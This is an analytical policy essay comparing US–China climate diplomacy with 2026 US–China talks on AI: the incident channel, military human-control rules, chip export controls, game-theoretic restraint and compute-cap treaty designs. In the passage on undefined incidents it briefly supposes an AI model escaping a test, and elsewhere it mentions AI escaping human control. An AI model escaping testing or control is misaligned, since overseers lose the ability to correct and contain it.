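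On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27. It needed 64, two-thirds of those voting. Before that vote, senators agreed by 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and to instruct the Secretary of State to propose that the Protocol's parties stop treating it as one. Two Republicans, Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah, had proposed the provision.

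Senators asked for much less in the 96–0 vote than in Byrd-Hagel, though the two look alike. China already had binding, scheduled limits on HFCs, so the HFC amendment met most of the 1997 test. It failed only the demand for "the same compliance period", and only on the strict reading that Trent Lott had favoured. The senators required the State Department to make the proposal but did not require other governments to accept it, and the United States ratified on 31 October with China's status unchanged. Senators could vote to complain about China and then vote for the treaty, an option the 1997 wording had not given them.

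The treaty also had advantages that Kyoto lacked. American chemical companies made the replacements for HFCs and wanted to sell them. Congress had already ordered the same phase-down in a 2020 law, so ratifying added little cost at home. From 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with countries that stay out, which gave American producers a reason to want the United States to join. The Paris Agreement has no such restriction on trade with non-members.

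Trump's January 2026 list of withdrawals includes the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved, but not the Montreal Protocol. This is some evidence that industry support and a trade penalty protect a treaty better than a Senate vote does. The protection is incomplete, because in May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency finalised changes that in effect delay its HFC standards by two to six years, according to Kolus and colleagues.

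### Antalya, November 2026

In October 2026, a few weeks before governments met in Antalya, Türkiye, the UN published its annual report on the gap between climate promises and climate goals. It estimated that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if countries kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier (Harlan, 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, New York Times). One cause was the abandoned American pledge. Because the estimate is based on pledges, it rises when a government drops one, even before the country's emissions change.

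COP31 overran by nearly two days and ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. In *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*, Hindustan Times called this the first such failure since Copenhagen. The draft decision kept references to carbon capture but did not mention fossil fuels, which governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). African governments objected that the draft gave no clear baseline for money to help poor countries adapt.

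The United States was still a party to the convention and could have taken part in COP31, but it sent no delegation. Before the conference opened, Nevitt (2026) predicted in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership* that people would judge it mainly by who filled the space the Americans had left. China made some effort to fill it. The leader of its delegation, Li Gao, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the delegation had taken part in talks on all 165 agenda items and held more than 50 bilateral ministerial meetings (*Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal*, 2026). Li warned governments against blaming one another and said China would carry out its own climate plan.

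The dispute in Antalya was over fossil fuels and money, rather than the old question of whether China must act alongside the rich countries. The governments that rejected the text did so because they thought it too weak. The absence of the United States does not by itself explain the failure, since the Americans had also stayed away from the previous year's conference in Belém, Brazil, and governments reached a decision there. Biniaz had warned in January, however, that agreement would be harder without the United States, which had often acted as a broker, and negotiators had used a US–China phrase to break the deadlock in Lima in 2014.

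## US–China talks on AI in 2026 and how far the climate comparison holds

Trump and Xi discussed artificial intelligence at their third meeting of 2026, in Shenzhen, three days before the climate conference in Antalya ended without a deal. Before they met, their governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. The two countries have not agreed on any limit on AI development.

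### What the two governments have agreed

The oldest understanding dates from November 2024, when Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards AI smarter than humans, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would cooperate. The agreement covers one use of AI and doesn't limit how capable either country's systems can be.

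Trump discussed AI on his state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

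Xi returned the visit in September. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version, which lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh of eight items.

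The climate announcements of 2014 to 2016 were joint texts. This time each government issued its own list, and the two lists use different names for the technology. The White House said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Neither government defined an incident in these lines, or said who must report one and how soon. A criminal's cyberattack using a Chinese model might count, and so might an American model's escape from a test, but a government that didn't want to report either one could decide that it didn't count.

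On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but not necessarily the results. Bessent added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

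In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and agreed on a rule for military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the rule.

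Bessent also gave more than one version of the rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

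Even a clear rule might achieve little, because an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends is still "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned VOA that commanders could rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He thought governments still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a conflict.

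Trump ruled out anything broader during the same trip. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but also said "we have to be careful".

### New chip controls three days before the meeting

On 16 November, between Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies. American law already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent access to these chips in other countries.

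According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a threshold amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, at its published speed. The licence requirement continues after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission for chips it already has.

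The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent's department had therefore helped write new restrictions on Chinese AI while he was promoting a dialogue with China about AI. He sees no conflict between the two. He may be right where the dialogue concerns human control of weapons, since a country can keep officers in charge of its missiles regardless of which chips it can buy.

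The climate comparison is weaker for a limit on AI development. During the climate talks, the United States complained about China's coal-fired power stations but didn't try to stop China from building them, and the two governments worked together on electricity grids and carbon capture. In AI, the United States is trying to hold back Chinese computing while asking China to cooperate on safety. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that an American proposal to cap computing power would be another export control in disguise.

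The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still did not cancel the meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and saw Trump as its best chance to do so. Xi's choice not to cancel is some evidence that the AI talks can survive a dispute over chips, at least while China hopes to get something from the president. But China broke off climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, and it could break off the AI talks just as easily.

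### The rival as a reason not to slow down

American officials have openly cited China as a reason to keep developing AI. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks.

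China's side of the rivalry is easier to see in its conduct than in its official statements. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply of chips. Liao told VOA that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In public, Xi has emphasized cooperation. In November 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 he gave the opening speech at an international meeting on AI governance in Shanghai (Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)).

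The two countries have partly switched positions since the Kyoto years. In 1997 the US Senate wanted binding commitments from every large emitter, and China refused even an optional clause. Now China proposes a global AI body and the United States refuses one. But China risks little by supporting such a body as long as the United States is sure to reject it. Some senators could likewise vote for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution expecting that China would never meet its terms. China's willingness to accept a limit on its own developers is untested.

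A more important difference is that Trump has not named any Chinese commitment that would lead him to accept a limit. The Senate did name one, and at least some senators would have supported a treaty if China had made it. Trump also has objections that no Chinese commitment would remove, chiefly that rules would "destroy the tremendous potential" of the technology. George W. Bush likewise had objections in 2001 that a Chinese limit would not have removed.

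The US and Chinese governments are watching each other on AI, but their rivalry has not yet led either one to offer to restrain its developers if the other does the same.

### Fewer countries, harder borders

The most encouraging part of the comparison is that an AI agreement may need fewer countries. China and the United States together accounted for only 38 percent of emissions in the official table for the Paris Agreement. The companies in the 2026 disputes over advanced models are American, such as OpenAI and Meta, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the two governments agreed on a limit, it would probably cover most of the world's leading developers, without their having to persuade nearly 200 other countries.

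The computers are more widely spread than the companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At the 2026 share, a treaty that counted only the chips on Chinese territory would record 75 of every 100 units, so China's true capacity would be a third higher than the official figure. At the 2027 share, it would be 50% higher.

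The climate convention mostly avoided this problem by counting emissions where they occur. That works for power stations, which stay in one place, but a company in Beijing can train a model on computers in Malaysia. The American rule deals with this by assigning computing power to the country where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A treaty would need a similar rule and help from the countries that host the data centres, which could then become holdouts themselves.

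### The advantage of being first

Officials in both countries think that leading in AI brings military and commercial power, and a government that gives up a lead may not get it back. In contrast, being the first to reach a given level of carbon dioxide emissions gave no country a military edge. Cutting emissions cost money and might have moved some factories abroad, but a country that regretted cutting early could burn more coal again the next year.

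This makes restraint harder than it was for climate, but still possible, even for one country acting alone. If the follower keeps to its own pace, the leader can delay its next model and stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. In September Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". On his lower figure, American developers could spend an extra six months testing a model and still be six months ahead. A larger lead therefore weakens the argument that competition leaves no time for caution.

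His critics and supporters could both object that nobody can measure the lead that precisely. If it is three months, a six-month delay would put China ahead. If the United States needs the lead itself, as Bessent argues about defence against cyberattacks, losing each month of it does some harm, even if the country stays in front. These objections are reasonable, but officials who rely on them have to argue that the lead is small or that the country needs all of it. It is harder to defend the claim that the lead is large but leaves no room to slow down.

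Trump's suspicion that China wants to stop American progress has some logic for certain kinds of limit. If both countries agreed never to build anything more powerful than today's best American model, China could keep advancing until it caught up. The gap would stay the same if both stopped training on the same day. Kyoto didn't have this problem because no country was trying to stay ahead in emissions.

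### Measuring emissions and measuring training

China and the United States argued for years over who could check China's emissions figures, though outsiders can estimate those emissions fairly easily. Burning a tonne of a given type of coal releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, so anyone with decent fuel data can calculate a country's emissions to within a modest error. That error is tolerable because the climate responds to total emissions from all countries over many years.

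AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon is *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model. It can be measured in principle, but most of the information needed is inside data centres, and a chip training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

Even a simple version of this involves a lot of paperwork, as the American chip rule shows. The exporter must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies indirectly own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. These checks establish who is renting the chips, but not what they are using them for.

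Even the location of the hardware is in dispute. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. DePue's post on X is far from proof, but if he is right, four companies used banned chips despite an export control system that dates from October 2022. The US government has no comparable system for finding out what a Chinese laboratory does with chips it owns legally.

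A small violation also matters more in AI. A country that hid 5 percent of its emissions would hardly change the climate, but one that hid 5 percent of its computing power might be able to train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent, depending on how much computing power the model needed. An agreement on training would therefore need far better checks than Paris has. The incident channel needs almost none, which is one reason it was easier to agree on.

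### Months and decades

Governments took almost ten years to get from the Berlin Mandate to a Kyoto Protocol in force, and five to get from Durban to a Paris Agreement in force. If the American lead in AI is between a year and 18 months, a negotiation as fast as the Paris one would last more than three times as long as the lead it was supposed to manage, and the systems under discussion would be obsolete before anyone signed.

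The 2026 talks have moved faster than the climate talks did. The two governments went from discussing guardrails in May to announcing a dialogue and a channel in September. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published after the May summit, credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. But the governments moved quickly on items that don't restrict anything. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who attended the Shenzhen summit's business meetings, thought both sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before they took on AI and chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Starting with easier issues is sensible if there is time. The climate negotiators started with refrigerants in 2013, more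 than two years before Paris.

The political timetable is also short. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump has two years left in office, almost exactly as long as Obama had when he stood beside Xi in 2014. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the climate record is discouraging about what happens once a president leaves office. One advantage of a short timetable is that a promise about AI in 2027 would fall due while Trump was still in office and could be blamed for breaking it. Obama's climate target fell due eight years after he left.

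### Companies between the governments

To meet its climate targets, a government has to change what millions of households, drivers and factories do. Only a small number of companies can train the most advanced AI models, so regulators have far fewer doors to knock on. But those companies have more influence over policy than any single power station did. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in a discussion for Brookings of that summer's AI summits, noted that corporate leaders now sit at the table. (The Kerry here is Cameron Kerry, not the former Secretary of State.)

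Their interests vary. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued repeatedly that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia had a clear financial interest in those sales, as Mobil had in avoiding carbon limits. Unlike the oil companies of 1997, some AI developers warn about their own product. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang himself called on researchers to act differently, which would constrain Meta much less than a pause or a ban.

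American chemical companies stood to profit from limits on HFCs because they could sell replacements. AI has no equivalent, since a company that sells chips has no replacement to sell if customers train fewer models.

An American president would also need legal authority over the companies. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the Commerce Department used to say its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power. The department had supported a bill to give it that authority, then issued the rule without waiting for Congress to act. Obama's Clean Power Plan, another regulation issued without a new law, never took effect. If an AI agreement depended on a regulation like that, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask what the United States would do if a court struck it down.

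### Does China have its own reasons to act?

China kept its climate targets after the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, partly because it had its own reasons for them, such as reducing smog. If China's leaders have comparable worries about AI, an agreement could survive bad relations with the United States.

Some influential people in China seem worried about AI. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, divides its risks into misuse, loss of control and harm to society, and calls loss of control the most concerning (Pekingnology). In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world must keep AI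 from becoming a "runaway wild horse" (quoted in MIRI's collection).

It is unclear how closely these views reflect the leadership's plans. Two of the three sources are scholars speaking for themselves, China Daily printed its interview with a note that the views were not necessarily its own, and an ambassador's speech commits his government to very little. The Chinese public is also not pressing the government over loss of control of AI as it did over smog, because no such incident has yet given people comparable cause for anger. Criminal misuse of AI is closer to smog because people can already see the damage, and it was a shared concern behind the May talks.

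A worry about AI also need not lead to a limit on it, just as China could have dealt with much of its smog without cutting carbon dioxide. A government worried about fraud or cyberattacks can require developers to test their models and screen their customers while helping them build more powerful models. In Washington, Bessent treats Chinese cyberattacks as a reason to build faster. Fear of losing control of AI could lead to a limit, but only if leaders came to believe that more testing was not enough and that some systems should not be built at all, which neither Xi nor Trump has said.

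## Ways to make US and Chinese AI commitments depend on each other

Neither government has offered to limit AI development, so nobody knows what limit either would accept. If both came to want one, they would still have to make each commitment depend on the other, so that neither country held back its developers while the other went ahead. The climate record offers several ways of doing this, but none dealt with a country that joined an agreement and then stopped complying. This matters more for AI, because that country could gain a lasting lead while the other still complied.

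### Five kinds of condition

| Form | Climate precedent | Position of the first mover | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature's advance condition | Byrd-Hagel Resolution, 1997 | Accepts a limit with no promise of anything in return | Opponents set terms that they expect the other country to refuse |
| Parallel pledges | Beijing announcement, 2014 | Exposed, but legally free to stop | A later government drops its pledge |
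| Simultaneous deposit | Hangzhou, 2016 | Nobody has to go first | The protection ends once both have joined |
| Entry into force only with both states | None; Paris could have taken effect without either | Can join early without taking on duties alone | Either state can hold up the agreement for years |
| Right to suspend after a breach | None; Paris has no such clause | Can stop restraining if the other cheats | Late detection, or a false accusation |

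Congress could write a better condition than the Senate did in 1997. The Byrd-Hagel Resolution opposed an American commitment without a Chinese one, but promised nothing if China agreed. A statute could cap large training runs and take effect on the day the president certified that China had an equivalent cap that was open to inspection. Chinese leaders would then know what they would get in return, though a president who disliked the American cap could still block it by refusing to certify China's.

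Parallel pledges suit measures that each government wants anyway, such as testing models before release, because a country loses little if the other fails to act. They are poorly suited to maintaining a cap that both sides are tempted to break. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team (2025), puts a parallel pledge at the start of a possible path to a full ban. In its scenario, the two heads of state declare that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

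Simultaneous deposit covers an exchange of documents, but a limit on training would also involve months of physical work. The two governments could divide that work into steps. Each might open a tenth of its large data centres to inspectors every month, and continue only if the other had done the same. If one country stopped, the other would have gone at most one step further. Equal steps are hard to define, though, when one country has far more chips. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, opening equal percentages would preserve its lead, while opening equal numbers would put all of China's chips under inspection when only a fifth of American chips were.

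### A two-player example

Suppose each government chooses between restraining its developers and letting them proceed. The invented scores below show how much it values each outcome.

| | Other country restrains | Other country proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Proceed | 3 in one version, 5 in the other | 2 |

When proceeding alone is worth 3, each government prefers to restrain if the other does too, but it may doubt that the other will. Let *q* be the probability that the other country restrains. Restraining is then worth 4*q* on average, and proceeding is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraining is at least as good as proceeding only if *q* is 2/3 or more. Two governments that both want a joint limit could therefore still race, because neither thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to restrain.

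When proceeding alone is worth 5, each country does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other proceeds. Both governments therefore proceed and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances of good faith don't solve it.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability *p*, and both countries then proceed and get 2 each. Against a partner that keeps its word, a cheater in the first version gets 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* on average. This is never more than 3, so restraint is better whatever the value of *p*. In the second version, a cheater gets 5 − 3*p* on average, from 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). This is no more than the 4 it would get from restraint if *p* is at least 1/3.

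Inspectors need a better chance than one in three if the prize for cheating is larger. If proceeding alone is worth *T*, their success rate must be at least (*T* − 4)/(*T* − 2), which is 3/4 when *T* is 10 and almost 9/10 when *T* is 20. Officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will permanently dominate the other are in effect assuming a very large *T*, so hardly any inspection system would satisfy them.

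The figure of 1/3 also applies only if each government is certain of the other's good faith. If a government has doubts, restraint is the better choice in the second version only when its confidence *q* is at least 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a government must still be two-thirds sure of its partner. If they catch four-fifths, 22 percent confidence is enough. Inspection helps in the first version too, where a 50 percent detection rate lowers the confidence required from 67 percent to 40 percent. Inspectors are therefore useful even to a government with no wish to cheat, because they limit its losses if it has misjudged the other side.

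False alarms, by contrast, make honest restraint less valuable and raise the detection rate needed. If inspectors wrongly report a violation one year in five and both countries go back to racing, honest restraint is worth 3.6 instead of 4. The detection rate needed in the second version then rises from 33 to 47 percent.

The scores can differ between the two countries. Suppose a renewed race is worth 3 to the United States, because it is ahead, and 1 to China. If cheating is still worth 5, China's inspectors would need a 1/2 chance of catching American cheating, while American inspectors would need only a 1/4 chance of catching Chinese cheating. The follower needs better inspections because the leader loses less if the agreement collapses. On these numbers, it is harder to assure China of American compliance than to assure the United States of Chinese compliance, though American debate tends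 to focus on whether the United States could trust China.

### Catching a breach in time

Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for secret AI training, but Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly a violation could happen. They worked out how long clusters of chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations at full rated speed. Their draft would ban training runs of that size.

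| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | Little or none |

Small clusters are easier to hide than large ones, but slower. The draft therefore lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and requires larger ones to be in a monitored facility.

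A government that decided to break the cap openly at a known data centre could do so within hours. The draft's dispute procedure would give it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Only inspectors or monitoring devices already on the site could react faster than that procedure.

A single run of that size would not be a catastrophe, however. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, which is ten times the proposed cap. Building something far more dangerous than existing models would probably take many runs, a large staff and months of work. Such a project is therefore likely to have a higher chance of being caught before it succeeds than of being stopped at its first violation.

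### Whose computing power counts

To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed parties with 55 percent of emissions. An AI agreement could use shares of computing power instead. Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing, China 15 and all other countries 10. The US and Chinese figures match the research group Epoch AI's estimate of where the world's AI chip clusters were in May 2025.

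| Threshold for entry into force | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| 55% | The United States |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States or China |
| Above 90% | The United States, China, or all the others acting together |

Under a 55 percent rule, the United States could block the agreement, but its 75 percent share would also let it bring the agreement into force alone. Unless the treaty also required a minimum number of states, the United States could be the only country with a limit, which is the opposite of what American senators wanted in 1997.

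To give China a veto as well, the threshold must exceed 85 percent, the combined share of all countries except China. It must not exceed 90 percent, or the countries other than the United States and China could block the agreement together. The gap between these limits is 5 points, the difference between China's share and those countries' combined share. If their combined share reached China's, no threshold would meet both conditions. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach about 11 percent and that Europe will hold less than that. If Europe held 5 percent, the combined share would be 16 percent, more than China's 15.

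The shares also depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. China had 15 percent by location, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The two estimates differ in date and coverage, so ownership does not explain the whole gap. A country with 5 percent would have a veto only if the threshold were above 95 percent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total by Epoch AI's count. Some of their data centres are abroad, and a location rule would add the chips in them to the host country's share.

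Counting chips by where they are made could give Taiwan a blocking share, even though China does not accept that Taiwan is a state. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues suggest leaving Taiwan outside the agreement but inspecting its factories under a separate arrangement. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections this way, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

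Smuggling adds another uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million would be almost 6 percent of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. To get credit for those chips, China would have to admit having them. Outside researchers can use customs and production data to estimate where chips are, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* does, but a treaty would need numbers that both governments accepted.

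A simpler clause could drop the percentages and name the two countries, so that the agreement takes effect when both the United States and China have deposited their documents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used this method in part. It required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states, and it took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature.

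### The price of two vetoes

Naming essential states can also keep a treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, and it still has not. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it. A list of two would be much less fragile, but either country could hold up the agreement, as Russia could with Kyoto. If the United States ratified first, China could ask for relief from chip controls before it followed. Depositing both ratifications at the same time would reduce this risk.

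Scher and colleagues would let both countries keep their vetoes after the agreement enters into force. Their draft creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can act only when both agree, and either can overrule the agreement's technical staff. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority, so eight members could have ordered an inspection of an American or Chinese site. Under the later draft, the suspected country can block such an inspection.

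The change makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since neither would willingly submit to a majority of other governments. It also makes the rules hard to tighten. The head of the technical staff can lower the cap in an emergency, but the lower cap lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. A fixed cap also grows weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, about the time from the Durban mandate to the Paris Agreement's entry into force, a training run at the cap could produce what once took 243 times as much computing. The draft restricts AI research partly to slow this trend, but a government that wanted a looser cap could veto every update.

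The vetoes would also restrict other countries. Under the draft, any training run above 10²² operations in a member state needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A French laboratory would need permission from both governments to train a new model with one-hundredth of the computing the cap allows. Countries that refused to join would lose access to large numbers of AI chips.

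### What the published drafts provide

The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, and none of them sets the conditions for entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties between states, a treaty without such a clause takes effect once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. If only two countries negotiate, each country's entry therefore depends on the other's, but if fifty negotiate, any one of them could block the treaty. MIRI describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that others would join later, so the default rule would suit it as long as the others stayed out of the negotiations.

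An agreement between two countries would leave the rest of the world free to continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Critics argue that this prospect would make the two governments unwilling to pause at all. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders. This is plausible while the chip supply stays concentrated, but it depends on the two countries cooperating over Taiwan's factories and on China giving up its effort to build a separate supply.

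Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". Government AI safety institutes would examine each model above a set amount of training compute while it was being developed. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure the developer paused. The three authors say the United States and China would need to be parties, but their recommendations don't include a rule for when the treaty would enter into force.

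"Conditional" here means that the treaty's restrictions depend on how dangerous a model is, not on what the other country does. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* urges Trump and Xi to sign an agreement of this kind. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where two of the paper's three authors work, proposed the treaty in Time in November 2024. Its proposal described a halt to unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Such a treaty is easier to sign than an immediate ban because developers can continue until the danger is near.

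The condition could still leave one country holding back alone. If the American institute judged a model too dangerous and its Chinese counterpart cleared a similar one, the United States would have to stop while China continued. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The governments could agree that a finding by either side binds both, but then each could halt the other's developers by declaring a model too dangerous. A joint panel would avoid that, but it would give each government another veto. Scholefield and colleagues also concede that existing tests cannot show that a model is safe.

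Proposals differ greatly over how much training to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues found lower limits ranging from 10²¹ operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵, in a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. That is a factor of 10,000, so two governments could agree in principle on a cap and still disagree widely about how much training it should cover.

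A more basic objection is that no such treaty is feasible soon. Researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review point to the rivalry between states, their different approaches to regulation and how slowly treaties are ratified. They favor building up voluntary standards and declarations first, and the 2026 talks have so far followed this approach. A voluntary standard needs no suspension clause, because either government can ignore it if the other does, but for the same reason it gives neither side much protection.

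Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect it to come if leaders grasp the danger. MIRI adds that a crisis or near miss might speed this up. Little work examines how this would happen in Beijing. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which tests a different treaty plan against the incentives in Chinese politics, calls this kind of analysis relatively neglected.

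### Suspension after a breach

In the two-player example, inspections deter cheating because the injured country can start proceeding as soon as it catches the cheater. An agreement has to allow this, because if the injured country had to observe its limit for another year, the cheater would keep most of the prize.

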